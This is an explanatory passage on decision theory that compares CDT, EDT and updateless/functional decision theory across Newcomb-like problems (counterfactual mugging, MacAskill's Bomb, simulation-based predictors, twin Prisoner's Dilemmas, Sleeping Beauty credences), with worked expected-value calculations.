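An updateless agent doesn't always give money away. It refuses in another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which termites would do $1,000,000 of damage to your house. A predictor who knows whether you have termites sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. A follower of EDT who receives the letter pays, because paying would mean that the house has no termites.

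Suppose the prior probability of termites is p, which doesn't depend on your policy. A payer receives the letter only when she has no termites, so her policy costs her an average of $1,000 × (1 - p). A refuser receives it only when she does have them, and pays nothing. So before any letter arrives, refusing is the better policy even by EDT's calculation. CDT also recommends refusing, for the simpler reason that paying doesn't remove termites.

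### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker's case, the policy of paying costs $1,000 in the same world where it saves your life. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov put the cost and the benefit in different worlds in March 2009, in a problem he called counterfactual mugging. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

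You can no longer receive the $10,000. CDT and EDT both value paying at -$100 and refusing at $0, and so does timeless decision theory once it has updated on the result of the toss. But before the toss, if Omega never makes mistakes, being a payer was worth

0.5 × $10,000 - 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being a refuser was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) puts it, the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and learning that you are in the tails world changes neither world's weight.

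If Omega's accuracy is R, a policy of paying is worth $5,000R - $50 and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000(1 - R), because Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Omega needn't be perfect for paying to be the better policy, since R only has to exceed 0.505.

This is a harder test for the updateless rule than the visible million. People who leave the thousand beside the million still get the million, but half of those who would pay Omega lose $100 and get nothing, even if Omega predicts perfectly. All they can say for their policy is that it was a good bet, so the case does little to persuade someone who doesn't already think she should honour good bets she never agreed to.

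### Precommitment under CDT

A follower of CDT who hears about these problems early enough often wants what the updateless rule recommends. The article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of CDT and EDT refuse Omega when the time comes but would see the value of agreeing beforehand. CDT may therefore seem to need only a habit of making useful commitments.

This is inadequate because of timing. Suppose that in the standard problem, with R = 0.99, the predictor scans the chooser's brain on Monday and fills the boxes straight away, and she chooses on Friday. On Sunday, a follower of CDT would pay up to $979,000 for a binding commitment to one-box, because it would affect what the scan finds. On Tuesday, the same commitment could no longer affect the large box and would lose her $1,000, so she would want at least that much to make it. An updateless agent leaves the thousand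 on Friday even if nobody offered her a commitment.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of CDT who can change how she decides will give up CDT for future problems of this kind but keep it for any already under way. So she one-boxes with a predictor who will examine her tomorrow and two-boxes with one who examined her yesterday, even if the two are equally accurate.

Some predictors base their prediction on something fixed before you can commit to a policy. Cooper and colleagues mention one that reads your DNA at birth. At any later point, CDT recommends two-boxing, because no commitment can change the DNA that the predictor read. But your policy can still be evidence about your DNA, and one-boxing remains the best policy on the EDT-like notion of ex ante value that Cooper and colleagues use.

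FDT's recommendation in the DNA case depends on how the predictor used the DNA. If it worked out from your genes how you would reason, its forecast depends on your decision function, and FDT recommends one-boxing. If it knew only that people with a certain gene tend to one-box, the link is an ordinary correlation under FDT, which then recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors are of this second kind, such as one that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT would then seldom recommend one-boxing, although one-boxing was supposed to be a large part of its appeal. He adds that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of predictor, so FDT's recommendation would have to flip at some arbitrary point as a prediction gradually became more sophisticated.

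Demski is willing to take both boxes against crude predictors. He also thinks that sudden switches are harmless, because any theory that compares expected values switches when a small change alters which option has the higher value. The first reply seems reasonable, since a predictor who knows only your nationality hasn't responded to anything about how you decide. The second is less convincing. When two expected values are nearly equal, little is at stake in choosing between them, but here a tiny change in the predictor could alter the calculated value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that working out what depends on a decision function is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

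They also use precommitment to argue for their theory. If it would be rational to bind yourself in advance, they say, it should be rational to act predictably as if you had. A causalist can reply that binding yourself early has effects that acting later doesn't. Committing on Sunday is worth $979,000 because it changes what the scan finds, but leaving the thousand on Friday doesn't change the scan. Some causalists, including James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that a rational person may want to commit to an act that would be irrational when the time came.

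Yudkowsky and Soares think this disqualifies CDT, because they expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. Updateless theories do, which is a real attraction. But they recommend themselves because an updateless agent always judges by the same prior, so this can't show that the prior is the right standard.

### Following the policy into a known loss

Updateless agents sometimes knowingly accept a loss, as when one leaves the thousand beside an empty large box under the strict rule. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations in such cases insane. He describes a blackmailer who has evidence that would ruin you and wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, so people who would refuse seldom receive demands. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even though you will be ruined. Schwarz replies that you are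 already being blackmailed, so you can't now choose not to be. In his example, your choice can't influence future blackmailers, because you know you will never be in such a situation again.

FDT recommends refusing because a refuser would probably never have received the demand. But Schwarz argues that someone who never receives a demand never refuses one, so FDT gives refusing a high value on the basis of situations in which nobody refuses. He thinks FDT should be presented as evaluating the hypothesis that FDT recommends refusing, rather than what would happen if you refused. This would make FDT clearer without making it wrong, and it fits the updateless rule, which compares policies rather than isolated acts.

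MacAskill's Bomb is the best-known case of this kind. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and put nothing there if she expected you to take Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she expected you to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

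Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under the updateless rule, you should take Left despite the bomb, provided that the prediction covered what you would do in this very situation. If that is your policy, you will find a bomb with probability 1/10²⁴ and otherwise take an empty Left box for free, whereas if your policy is to take Right, you almost always pay $100. If your death would be as bad as losing D dollars, the policy of taking Left costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average, which is less than $100 if D is less than 10²⁶. For someone who values her life at $10 million, the average cost is far less than a cent.

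The proviso matters because, as one commenter on MacAskill's post points out, the original story doesn't say what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, you can adopt a policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor then expects you to take Left and leaves it empty, so if you do find a bomb, you can pay the $100 to take Right without having given up anything. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes this way out by specifying, in its version of the case, that Omega predicted what you would do on seeing a bomb.

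Nobody would really be so sure of the predictor, though. Suppose you judged in advance that there was some chance s that whoever set up the boxes would put a bomb in Left regardless of your policy. If you value your life at $10 million, the expected cost of a policy of taking Left exceeds $100 once s is more than 1 in 100,000. An updateless agent with ordinary doubts would therefore take Right. This makes the theory less alarming in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who is asking what you should do if the story is true and you know it.

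MacAskill proposes that if you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the act with the best result. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it, and FDT doesn't. Demski rejects the principle for cases where there was uncertainty earlier. He compares someone who finds the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, since the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad.

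The comparison is incomplete because the gambler can't get her stake back, while the person facing the bomb can still escape for $100. She is more like a gambler who may withdraw after seeing the dice. Demski could answer that the predictor offers such good odds only to people who won't withdraw. That is true, and it explains why being such a person is valuable, but it doesn't by itself give her a reason to burn once she sees the bomb.

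Later in the same comments, one commenter suggests that taking Right seems correct only because the chooser didn't make a useful commitment before she opened her eyes. Someone else replies that, since she made no commitment, a selfish person can rationally take Right, and the first commenter agrees.

MacAskill's solution is to evaluate acts and characters separately, using CDT for both. It might be best to be someone who pays drivers and refuses blackmailers, because other people respond to your character. But once you are safely in the city, the best act is still to keep the money. Demski objects that this only separates the questions. He thinks the best way of deciding should produce the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. MacAskill doesn't have to accept this, just as a general can want brave soldiers without believing that each act of bravery is good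 for the soldier.

More recent defences of FDT haven't answered MacAskill's objection. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if we assume that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. But MacAskill can grant this dependence in Bomb, since his objection is that it doesn't matter after you know where the bomb is.

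*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives the same recommendations but attributes them to something outside decision theory, roughly a reason to cooperate with your past self. A defender can then admit that taking Right is better for you now, but faces a new question about how much you owe your past self. Most people would give up $100 to keep to an earlier plan, but hardly anyone would give up their life to save their past self $100.

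### Predictors who reward the opposite policy

The updateless rule needs a prior over the predictors you might meet, because some predictors would reverse what it recommends. For example, a contrary predictor might fill the large box only for people who would take both boxes if they saw it full. Two-boxers who meet this predictor get $1,001,000.

Suppose you face one of two perfect predictors but can't tell which. The contrary one has prior probability c, and Drescher's has probability 1 - c. Matching the box is worth (1 - c)M + ck, and always two-boxing is worth k + cM, so matching is better only if c is below (M - k)/(2M - k), or about 0.49975. The case for leaving the thousand therefore depends on thinking that a predictor who rewards restraint is at least slightly more likely than one who punishes it.

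Having a separate policy entry for each predictor, even if you knew which one you faced, doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, because another predictor can reward you for your entry for Omega. Suppose a rival of Omega's gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega, and both predict perfectly. If your prior probability was m of meeting Omega and r of meeting the rival, a policy of paying Omega was worth $4,950m and a policy of refusing was worth $10,000r. You should pay only if r is less than 0.495m.

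An updateless agent has to make this comparison even when she is talking to Omega and has learned that the rival doesn't exist, whereas an agent who updates can then ignore the rival. The comparison is easier for the hitchhiker, because drivers who want their money are surely more common than drivers who rescue only people who won't pay. It is much less clear that Omegas are more common than rivals.

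Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude some hostile predictors as unfair. They imagine one that rewards only people who decide by picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and they agree that losing to it wouldn't discredit a theory. On their view, a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes people directly for how they decide, and not just for what they will do. They consider Newcomb's predictor fair because anyone who predictably takes one box will get the million.

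But the contrary predictor and Omega's rival also respond only to predicted acts, so this test doesn't exclude them. Schwarz argues that no independent standard of fairness makes FDT the winner. A causalist can say that the standard Newcomb problem is unfair too, since the result depends partly on what is already in the large box. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, and that he would hope she didn't follow it if people burned followers of FDT at the stake.

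An updateless theorist can accept all of this. She chooses the best policy given the prior, and she doesn't claim that the same policy is best under every prior. The drawback is that her advice about the boxes in front of you depends on guesses about predictors you will never meet.

### Which moment counts as "before"

The prior also has to be taken from a particular moment. Suppose that Omega tossed its coin on Monday, you learned on Tuesday that it had landed tails, and Omega told you about its offer on Wednesday. Paying was the best policy given your beliefs on Monday morning, but by Tuesday night you were certain of tails, so by those beliefs paying could only lose you $100.

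Dai's algorithm has a natural starting point because a programmer gives it probabilities and preferences before it runs. A commenter on Dai's post proposes that the algorithm should return whatever its creator would have wanted when writing it. People have no equivalent starting point, since a newborn has no usable opinions about coins and predictors, and an adult's opinions already reflect years of evidence that a strictly updateless agent would have to set aside.

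Demski instead suggests that anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how people come to be in it, and that we should judge policies by the probabilities this process gives. In Bomb, these probabilities come from the predictor's error rate. But people could come to face the same choice in another way. Suppose the organisers first load the boxes for thousands of people, and then recruit you because there is a bomb in your Left box. Taking Left is the best policy if we start from the loading, but paying the $100 is best if we start from the recruitment, because the bomb is then certain.

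In an example from Schwarz, the moment from which you choose a policy determines whether your own existence is in question. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT, as you do. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you prefer a miserable life to not existing. So FDT recommends having children, and you end up much worse off than a follower of CDT who has none. This recommendation depends on using a prior from before your birth. Under any later prior, your existence is already settled, and the best policy is to remain childless.

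Going back further doesn't always help, because some facts were never uncertain in the ordinary sense. Omega could replace the coin with a calculation and ask for $100 if the millionth digit of π is odd. A prior that incorporates all of arithmetic gives the true answer a probability of 1 from the start, so if the digit is odd, a policy of paying was never a good bet by that prior. To recommend paying, the theory needs a prior that treats the digit as uncertain, and Demski acknowledges that the simple definition of the best policy doesn't cover this sort of uncertainty.

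## When the predictor runs a copy of you

Updateless decision theory and FDT recommend one-boxing because they drop the rule that only the causal effects of your act count. A follower of CDT may be able to keep that rule and still one-box if the predictor predicts her choice by simulating her. She may be unable to tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one, who decides before the predictor fills the boxes.

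### How the argument developed

Aaronson's *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (November 2005) asks what a reliable predictor would have to know. In his example, someone standing before the boxes gets annoyed with the predictor, remembers a pompous counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in three phrases from the memory, and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to know about the camp. Aaronson calls predicting the choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could also predict everything else about you.

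Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a good enough simulation of you is another you. Pinching yourself won't tell you which one you are, because the other one does the same. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will, he says that if you are the simulation and you choose both boxes, you cause the predictor to leave out the million.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives much the same argument. He had written a paper on the idea some twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. He also reverses the advice of Nozick's well-informed friend. If you are in a simulation, the friend behind the box may not be there, but if she is and understands the situation, she will advise you to take only the large box.

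David Lewis came close to this in 1979, when he wrote that a good way to predict him would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that such passages appear in the literature without any mention that you might be the replica.

### The calculation

Let s be your credence that you are the simulated chooser. Assume for now that you want the real chooser to have as much money as possible, whichever of the two you are. The real chooser then ends up with:

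| | You are real, box full | You are real, box empty | You are simulated, real chooser one-boxes | You are simulated, real chooser two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If you are real, two-boxing is better by k. If you are simulated, one-boxing is better by M, because it makes the predictor fill the box. Neither act dominates the other, so the usual argument for two-boxing fails, and CDT has to weigh the columns. The expected gain from one-boxing is

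sM - (1 - s)k.

At s = 1/2 this is $500,000 - $500 = $499,500. Neal gives the same figure, as do Cooper and colleagues. One-boxing is better whenever s exceeds k/(M + k), or 1/1001. The threshold is this low only because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the large box held $10,000, the threshold would be 1/11.

It doesn't matter what you think the other chooser will do, because the gain is the same in both "real" columns and in both "simulated" ones. For example, a mathematics student's forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, assumes that s is 1/2 and that the other chooser is equally likely to take one box or two. One-boxing is then worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750, again a difference of $499,500.

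EDT also favours one-boxing here, by $999,000 × R in Neal's calculation. With a nearly perfect predictor, that is about twice the CDT figure. If both choosers take one box instead of two, the real one gains $999,000. CDT counts only the effect of your own decision, while EDT also counts the other chooser's decision to the extent that yours is evidence of it. At R = 1/2, your decision is no evidence about the other chooser's, and the two theories give the same figure.

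The student's post applies the same reasoning to counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 after tails and would have given you $10,000 after heads if it expected you to pay. Suppose Omega simulates you only if the coin lands heads, and lets the simulation believe that it landed tails. Then exactly one chooser hears the request, a simulated one after heads or a real one after tails. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 - 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 more than refusing, the same as before the toss. So a follower of CDT pays because she suspects that the coin landed heads, whereas an updateless agent pays even though it accepts that the coin landed tails.

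### Does accurate prediction require a simulation?

Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, which might depend on a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could let the choice depend on any feeling or memory you liked. Another reader doubted this, because people have limited powers of thought and can't base a decision on any aspect of their experience they choose. Aaronson then made a narrower claim, that the predictor has to reproduce your choice and whatever the choice depends on, so it creates another you at least while you are thinking about the boxes.

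A reader raised a more awkward objection. If Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether you knew the argument and accepted it. Anyone else with a settled opinion, such as someone who has spent a career defending two-boxing, is also easy to predict without a simulation. A simulation seems necessary only if the predictor must also be right about people who are still undecided.

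The predictor's accuracy therefore matters a good deal. A student suggested that limited data would usually be enough to predict someone well, and Aaronson agreed that this was probably true. He had once written a simple program to guess which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time. One student held it to exactly 50% and explained that he "just used his free will". EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%, so a program of roughly this quality could be enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, even though nobody would think they might be a simulation running inside it.

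Neal accepts this, and claims only that a simulation is needed for an accuracy of about 0.9999. A predictor that good has to be right about people whose choice might depend on whether an old memory comes to mind, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Statistics on earlier participants wouldn't help, because none of those participants' brains would be similar enough. In his 2006 paper, Neal leaves it to anyone who takes the problem seriously as a paradox to suggest another method that doesn't rely on influences from the future, which Nozick ruled out.

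Physics may not allow perfect simulations, because under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. Neal guesses that a predictor could still, in principle, create a conscious being very much like you, but that for some people that being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. This would limit the predictor's accuracy without affecting the CDT calculation, which doesn't involve R. A mediocre record doesn't rule out simulation either, since the predictor might simulate everyone almost perfectly but have a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly.

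You also don't have to be sure that the predictor uses simulations. Neal sets aside the case where you only suspect it, but this case is important because the threshold is so low. Suppose your credence that the predictor simulates people is h, and that if it does, you are equally likely to be either chooser. Then s is about h/2, or about h if you think that finding yourself in this position makes it more likely that there are two choosers. CDT would therefore favour one-boxing if h is above about 1 in 500 on the first estimate, or 1 in 1,000 on the second. Most versions of the story tell us nothing about the predictor's methods, so it is hard to be confident enough to rule out simulation at that level. At such small probabilities, though, other far-fetched possibilities matter too, such as a predictor that simulates you and rewards the real you for taking both boxes.

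### Could you be the simulation?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that what a mind experiences depends on the processes it carries out, not on what it is made of. If so, a detailed enough simulation of your thoughts has experiences just like yours. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation feels nothing. Since she knows she has feelings, she can conclude that she is the real chooser, and under CDT she should take both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow, and says he would treat an unfeeling simulation like a predictor that sorts people into categories.

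The unfeeling simulation would go through the same steps, calculate that it had feelings and must be real, and take both boxes, so the real chooser would find the large box empty. Under CDT, this gives her no reason to choose differently, because nothing she does can affect the simulation.

Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to make the argument without appealing to experiences. Perhaps whether you should identify with something depends only on how it behaves or functions. If the prediction is bound to match your act, you might then treat it as an exact copy of yourself, even if the predictor hasn't simulated you. Aaronson's definition of "you" has a similar effect. But this approach gives up what made the original argument persuasive. A person can wonder whether she is in a simulation because everything would look the same to her if she were. A forecast on a slip of paper has no experiences,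 so it is hard to see how she could wonder whether she is one.

Even a conscious simulation might be able to tell what it is. To prevent this, the predictor has to reproduce the room as well as the person, and seal the real room off from the outside world. It also has to finish before the real chooser starts deliberating. (If the computer is too slow, Neal points out, the predictor could in theory delay the real chooser by putting her in a strong gravitational field.)

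Suppose the simulated room has flaws that a careful person would notice. She should take one box if she sees a flaw and both boxes if she doesn't. The simulated chooser takes one box, so the predictor fills the large box, and the real chooser takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. The predictor would be wrong about everyone who reasoned like this, so if its record with careful people is good, they probably haven't found any flaws.

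If you might be a simulation, your surroundings might be an illusion, and you have less reason to believe the rest of the story, including that a real chooser will get the money. Neal admits that this concern would "loom large" in practice, but sets it aside. One of Aaronson's readers argued that boxes in a simulated world can't be filled in advance, since whoever runs the simulation can wait for your choice before deciding what is in them. Aaronson answered that you are trying to maximise the earnings of the version of you in the real world, where boxes obey ordinary physics.

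### Why would the simulation care about the money?

That answer assumes that the simulated chooser wants the real one to be rich. But the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off once it has chosen, so the simulation won't get to spend anything. If a simulated you would care only about itself, its choice makes no difference to it. You should then decide as if you were real, and Neal agrees that CDT would recommend two boxes as usual. The student paper *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* calls the assumption that the simulation cares about the real chooser a possible "failure point" of the theory, and defends it mainly as something you would want to build into an agent you were designing.

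Neal thinks such selfishness would be bizarre, because the simulated chooser has almost the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He even doubts that it would be coherent, because she would have to care about herself without caring about people who closely resemble her. But who she is changes from minute to minute, so if she had only this concern, she would have no reason to care about her own future either.

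This last step is open to question. Most people think they have a special connection to their future selves, who will remember being them. A simulation that is about to end has no such connection to the real chooser, so someone could save for her retirement without caring what happens to a duplicate.

But the argument needs very little sympathy. Suppose that if you were the simulation, you would value a dollar for the real chooser at a fraction c of a dollar for yourself. At s = 1/2, one-boxing is better if cM exceeds k, so c only has to be greater than 0.001. Neal (2006) also mentions a case that avoids the difficulty altogether, in which you always intended to give the money to a good cause. Both choosers then want the same thing, so it doesn't matter whether they are the same person.

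### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

Some people think a follower of CDT who one-boxes for this reason has stopped following CDT. A commenter on the student's post objected that CDT doesn't allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. The student replied that every cause comes before its effect. The predictor scans the real chooser and runs the simulation, the simulated chooser decides, the predictor fills the boxes, and then the real chooser decides. Another commenter compared the chooser's uncertainty to that of someone who knows from family lore that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is a grandchild or great-grandchild.

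This defence seems right. CDT has never required people to know their causal situation, only to weigh the possibilities.

The objection that the problem has changed is harder to answer. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but someone who might be a simulation doesn't know this. Neal accepts that this may violate the problem's conditions. If it does, he says, no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is possible, because such a predictor would have to simulate the chooser.

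Two-boxers can therefore keep their position on the problem as philosophers usually define it. But one-boxers may lose an argument they often use, which is that one-boxing seems obviously right when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only a simulator could be that accurate, CDT also recommends one-boxing in that case, so the intuition gives us no reason to prefer a rival theory to CDT.

In his 2001 meta-Newcomb problem, which involves no copies, the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately dropped the condition about timing. Either the predictor has already filled the large box or left it empty, based on a forecast, or it will do so after it sees your choice. If it waits, one-boxing gets you $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so one-boxing is better by M - k. If it has already acted, one-boxing is worse by k. If t is your credence that it will wait, the expected gain from one-boxing is t(M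 - k) - (1 - t)k, or tM - k, so CDT favours one-boxing when t exceeds k/M, which is 1/1000.

Bostrom then adds a second predictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both you and the first predictor. This meta-predictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will move after you, or you will take one box and the first predictor has already moved. If you expect to take both, your choice will determine what is in the large box, so CDT recommends taking one, but if you expect to take one, the contents are already fixed, so CDT recommends taking both. Once a follower of CDT is sure which choice she will make, she will therefore prefer the other, whereas EDT recommends taking one box.

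The simulation argument doesn't have this instability, because Neal assumes that your choice is no evidence about whether you are real. You can become certain that you will one-box and still think it equally likely that you are the simulation.

Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer against both kinds of predictor: take one box if the predictor simulates you, and both if it relies on categories. To support the second verdict, he imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor is right about 80% of the townspeople, and might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. You don't know which of these differences are linked to how people choose. Neal thinks that if you knew the link, whatever it was, it would be clear that you should take both boxes, so you should also take both when you don't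 know it.

An evidentialist agrees with him about simulators but not about the town. His argument about the town also uses the sure-thing principle, which she rejects when her choice is evidence about what the box contains.

### When the predictor runs several simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and go with the majority. Neal works out what happens with three simulations, if every chooser, real or simulated, independently takes one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulated choosers one-box with probability

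q = 3p²(1 - p) + p³,

and the real chooser's expected winnings are qM + (1 - p)k. With the usual sums, these are highest when p is about 0.999833, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08, or eight cents more than you would get by always one-boxing.

The gain comes from the vote, because if one simulated chooser takes both boxes, the other two usually outvote her and the predictor still fills the large box. The real chooser gets an extra $1,000 whenever she takes both. With a single simulation, no others can outvote a chooser who takes both boxes, so always one-boxing is best.

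A follower of CDT who didn't know which chooser she was would arrive at the same value of p. In Neal's calculation, she has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, but her vote then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 - p). One-boxing is therefore better than two-boxing by

(3/4) × 2p(1 - p)M - (1/4)k,

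and this is zero at p = 0.999833. If she thought the choosers were one-boxing slightly more often than that, she would rather two-box, and if slightly less often, she would rather one-box. The policy is therefore stable, and she has no wish to depart from it.

By the same formula, if she is certain that all the others will take both boxes, her own vote can't change the majority, and two-boxing looks better by $250. Always two-boxing is then also a policy that CDT gives her no reason to leave, although it earns only $1,000. But if she thinks each of the others has even a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking one box, one-boxing is already better, and it becomes more attractive as she grows more inclined to one-box.

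Neal thinks his result refutes the idea that you and your simulations are one person who must make the same choice. You and your simulations use the same probability, but your choices can differ, and the best policy takes advantage of this.

### The exact twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the cases so far, the copy's choice affects what the real chooser gets. Copies can also play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Cooper and colleagues credit the version with a twin to Steven Brams (1975) and Lewis (1979).

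In Neal's example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers, and each has arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last minute, each discovers that she can cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Sue leaves the payment to Alice | Sue pays herself |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the payment to Sue | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice pays herself | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

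These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with Sue's decision in place of the prediction. Lewis concluded that each prisoner in such a dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, since the other's choice serves as a more or less reliable simulation of her own. EDT favours cooperating if the probability that Sue cooperates given that Alice cooperates and the probability that Sue defects given that Alice defects average more than 0.5005.

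Weak evidence is enough to meet this condition. Suppose Alice's opinion about people like herself and Sue is what it would be if she had watched a number of them choose and seen half cooperate. Neal calculates that, under EDT, she should cooperate as long as the number watched is below 1,000.

Neal thinks that both should defect, because Sue's choice isn't a prediction about Alice specifically. Sue resembles Alice only in being an embezzler too, so her choice is equally good evidence about what any other embezzler would do. This reason no longer applies if Sue is an atom-for-atom copy of Alice in an identical room. The case for cooperating is then as strong as it could be, and someone following EDT would compare $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting.

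A selfish follower of CDT still defects against an exact copy. Suppose she doesn't know whether she is Alice or Sue. Whichever she is, cancelling the payment earns her an extra $1,000, and leaving it gives $1,000,000 to someone else. The credence s plays no role in the calculation, because cooperating earns her nothing in either case. Being a copy, or being unsure which copy you are, therefore changes CDT's answer only if your act can also cause a payoff you care about.

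If Sue decided by simulating Alice and doing whatever the simulated Alice did, you might be the simulated Alice. In that case, cooperating would cause Sue to send the million to the real Alice. If you cared about the real Alice, the gain from cooperating would again be sM - (1 - s)k.

The exact twin case also challenges Neal's claim that the simulated chooser would care about the real one. He argued that her indifference would be bizarre, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and she can't be sure which she is. Both points also apply to exact twins who don't know which twin they are. If Neal's argument is good, they should care about each other too, and CDT recommends that they cooperate as long as each values the other's money at more than 0.001 of her own. But if selfish exact twins are possible, then so is a selfish simulation, and the argument for one-boxing must include some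 other reason why the simulation would care about the real chooser.

### Being one of two copies, or being what both compute

A follower of FDT cooperates with the exact twin even if she is completely selfish. She thinks of herself as choosing the output of a computation that both twins carry out, so she compares a world where both cooperate with one where both defect. She would get $1,000,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. A follower of CDT thinks of herself as one of the twins and doesn't know which. Cooper and colleagues point out that someone who reasons from simulations can influence either her physical choice or the prediction, but not both. Theories like FDT treat her as influencing both at once.

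With a perfect simulator, one-boxing is therefore worth $999,000 more than two-boxing under FDT, and $499,500 more under CDT if s = 1/2. Both theories recommend taking one box. Neal suggests that a simulation accurate enough to be conscious makes FDT superfluous. His suggestion is plausible for a single simulation that cares about the real chooser, but not for selfish twins. The theories can also differ when the predictor runs three simulations. A follower of CDT who is certain that the other copies will take both boxes has no reason to change her choice, while a follower of FDT considers changing all the copies' choices together.

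FDT needs an account of what would be true if a computation had a different output, but it doesn't require the simulation to have experiences or to care about anyone. The simulation argument uses only ordinary causation, but it assumes that there are two choosers and that you might be either of them.

Neal raises a doubt about that last condition when he considers choosers that are computer programs. A program is easy to copy exactly, and a predictor could run the copy on a faster computer to learn the result in advance. But if two computers run the same program on the same inputs, it isn't obvious whether there are two conscious beings or only one. If there is only one, that being can't wonder which run it is. Its decision takes place in both runs, one of which happens before the predictor fills the box.

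## How likely is it that you are the copy?

If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation and you can't tell whether you are in it, the natural credence that you are the simulated chooser is 1/2. Choosing a credence is harder when the number of choosers is uncertain, for example because the predictor simulates only some people. Philosophers have two main rules for such cases, and a follower of CDT may one-box under one rule and two-box under the other.

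### Thirding and halving

The usual example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each waking seems the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

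Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives the standard argument for each answer. Halvers say that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, because it was 1/2 on Sunday and she has learned nothing since. She always knew that she would wake at least once. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

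Thirding and halving are named after these two answers, but the rules may give other fractions in other problems. Under thirding, you weight each possible world by the number of times someone in your position appears in it. Under halving, you keep each world's initial probability and divide it equally among the people in it you might be.

Cooper and colleagues describe a 75% accurate predictor that raises the same question. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it ignores you and fills the large box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The large box is therefore full 75% of the time for one-boxers and 25% for two-boxers.

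After heads there is one chooser, and after tails there are two. Your credences should be:

| | Heads, you are real | Tails, you are real | Tails, you are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halving | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

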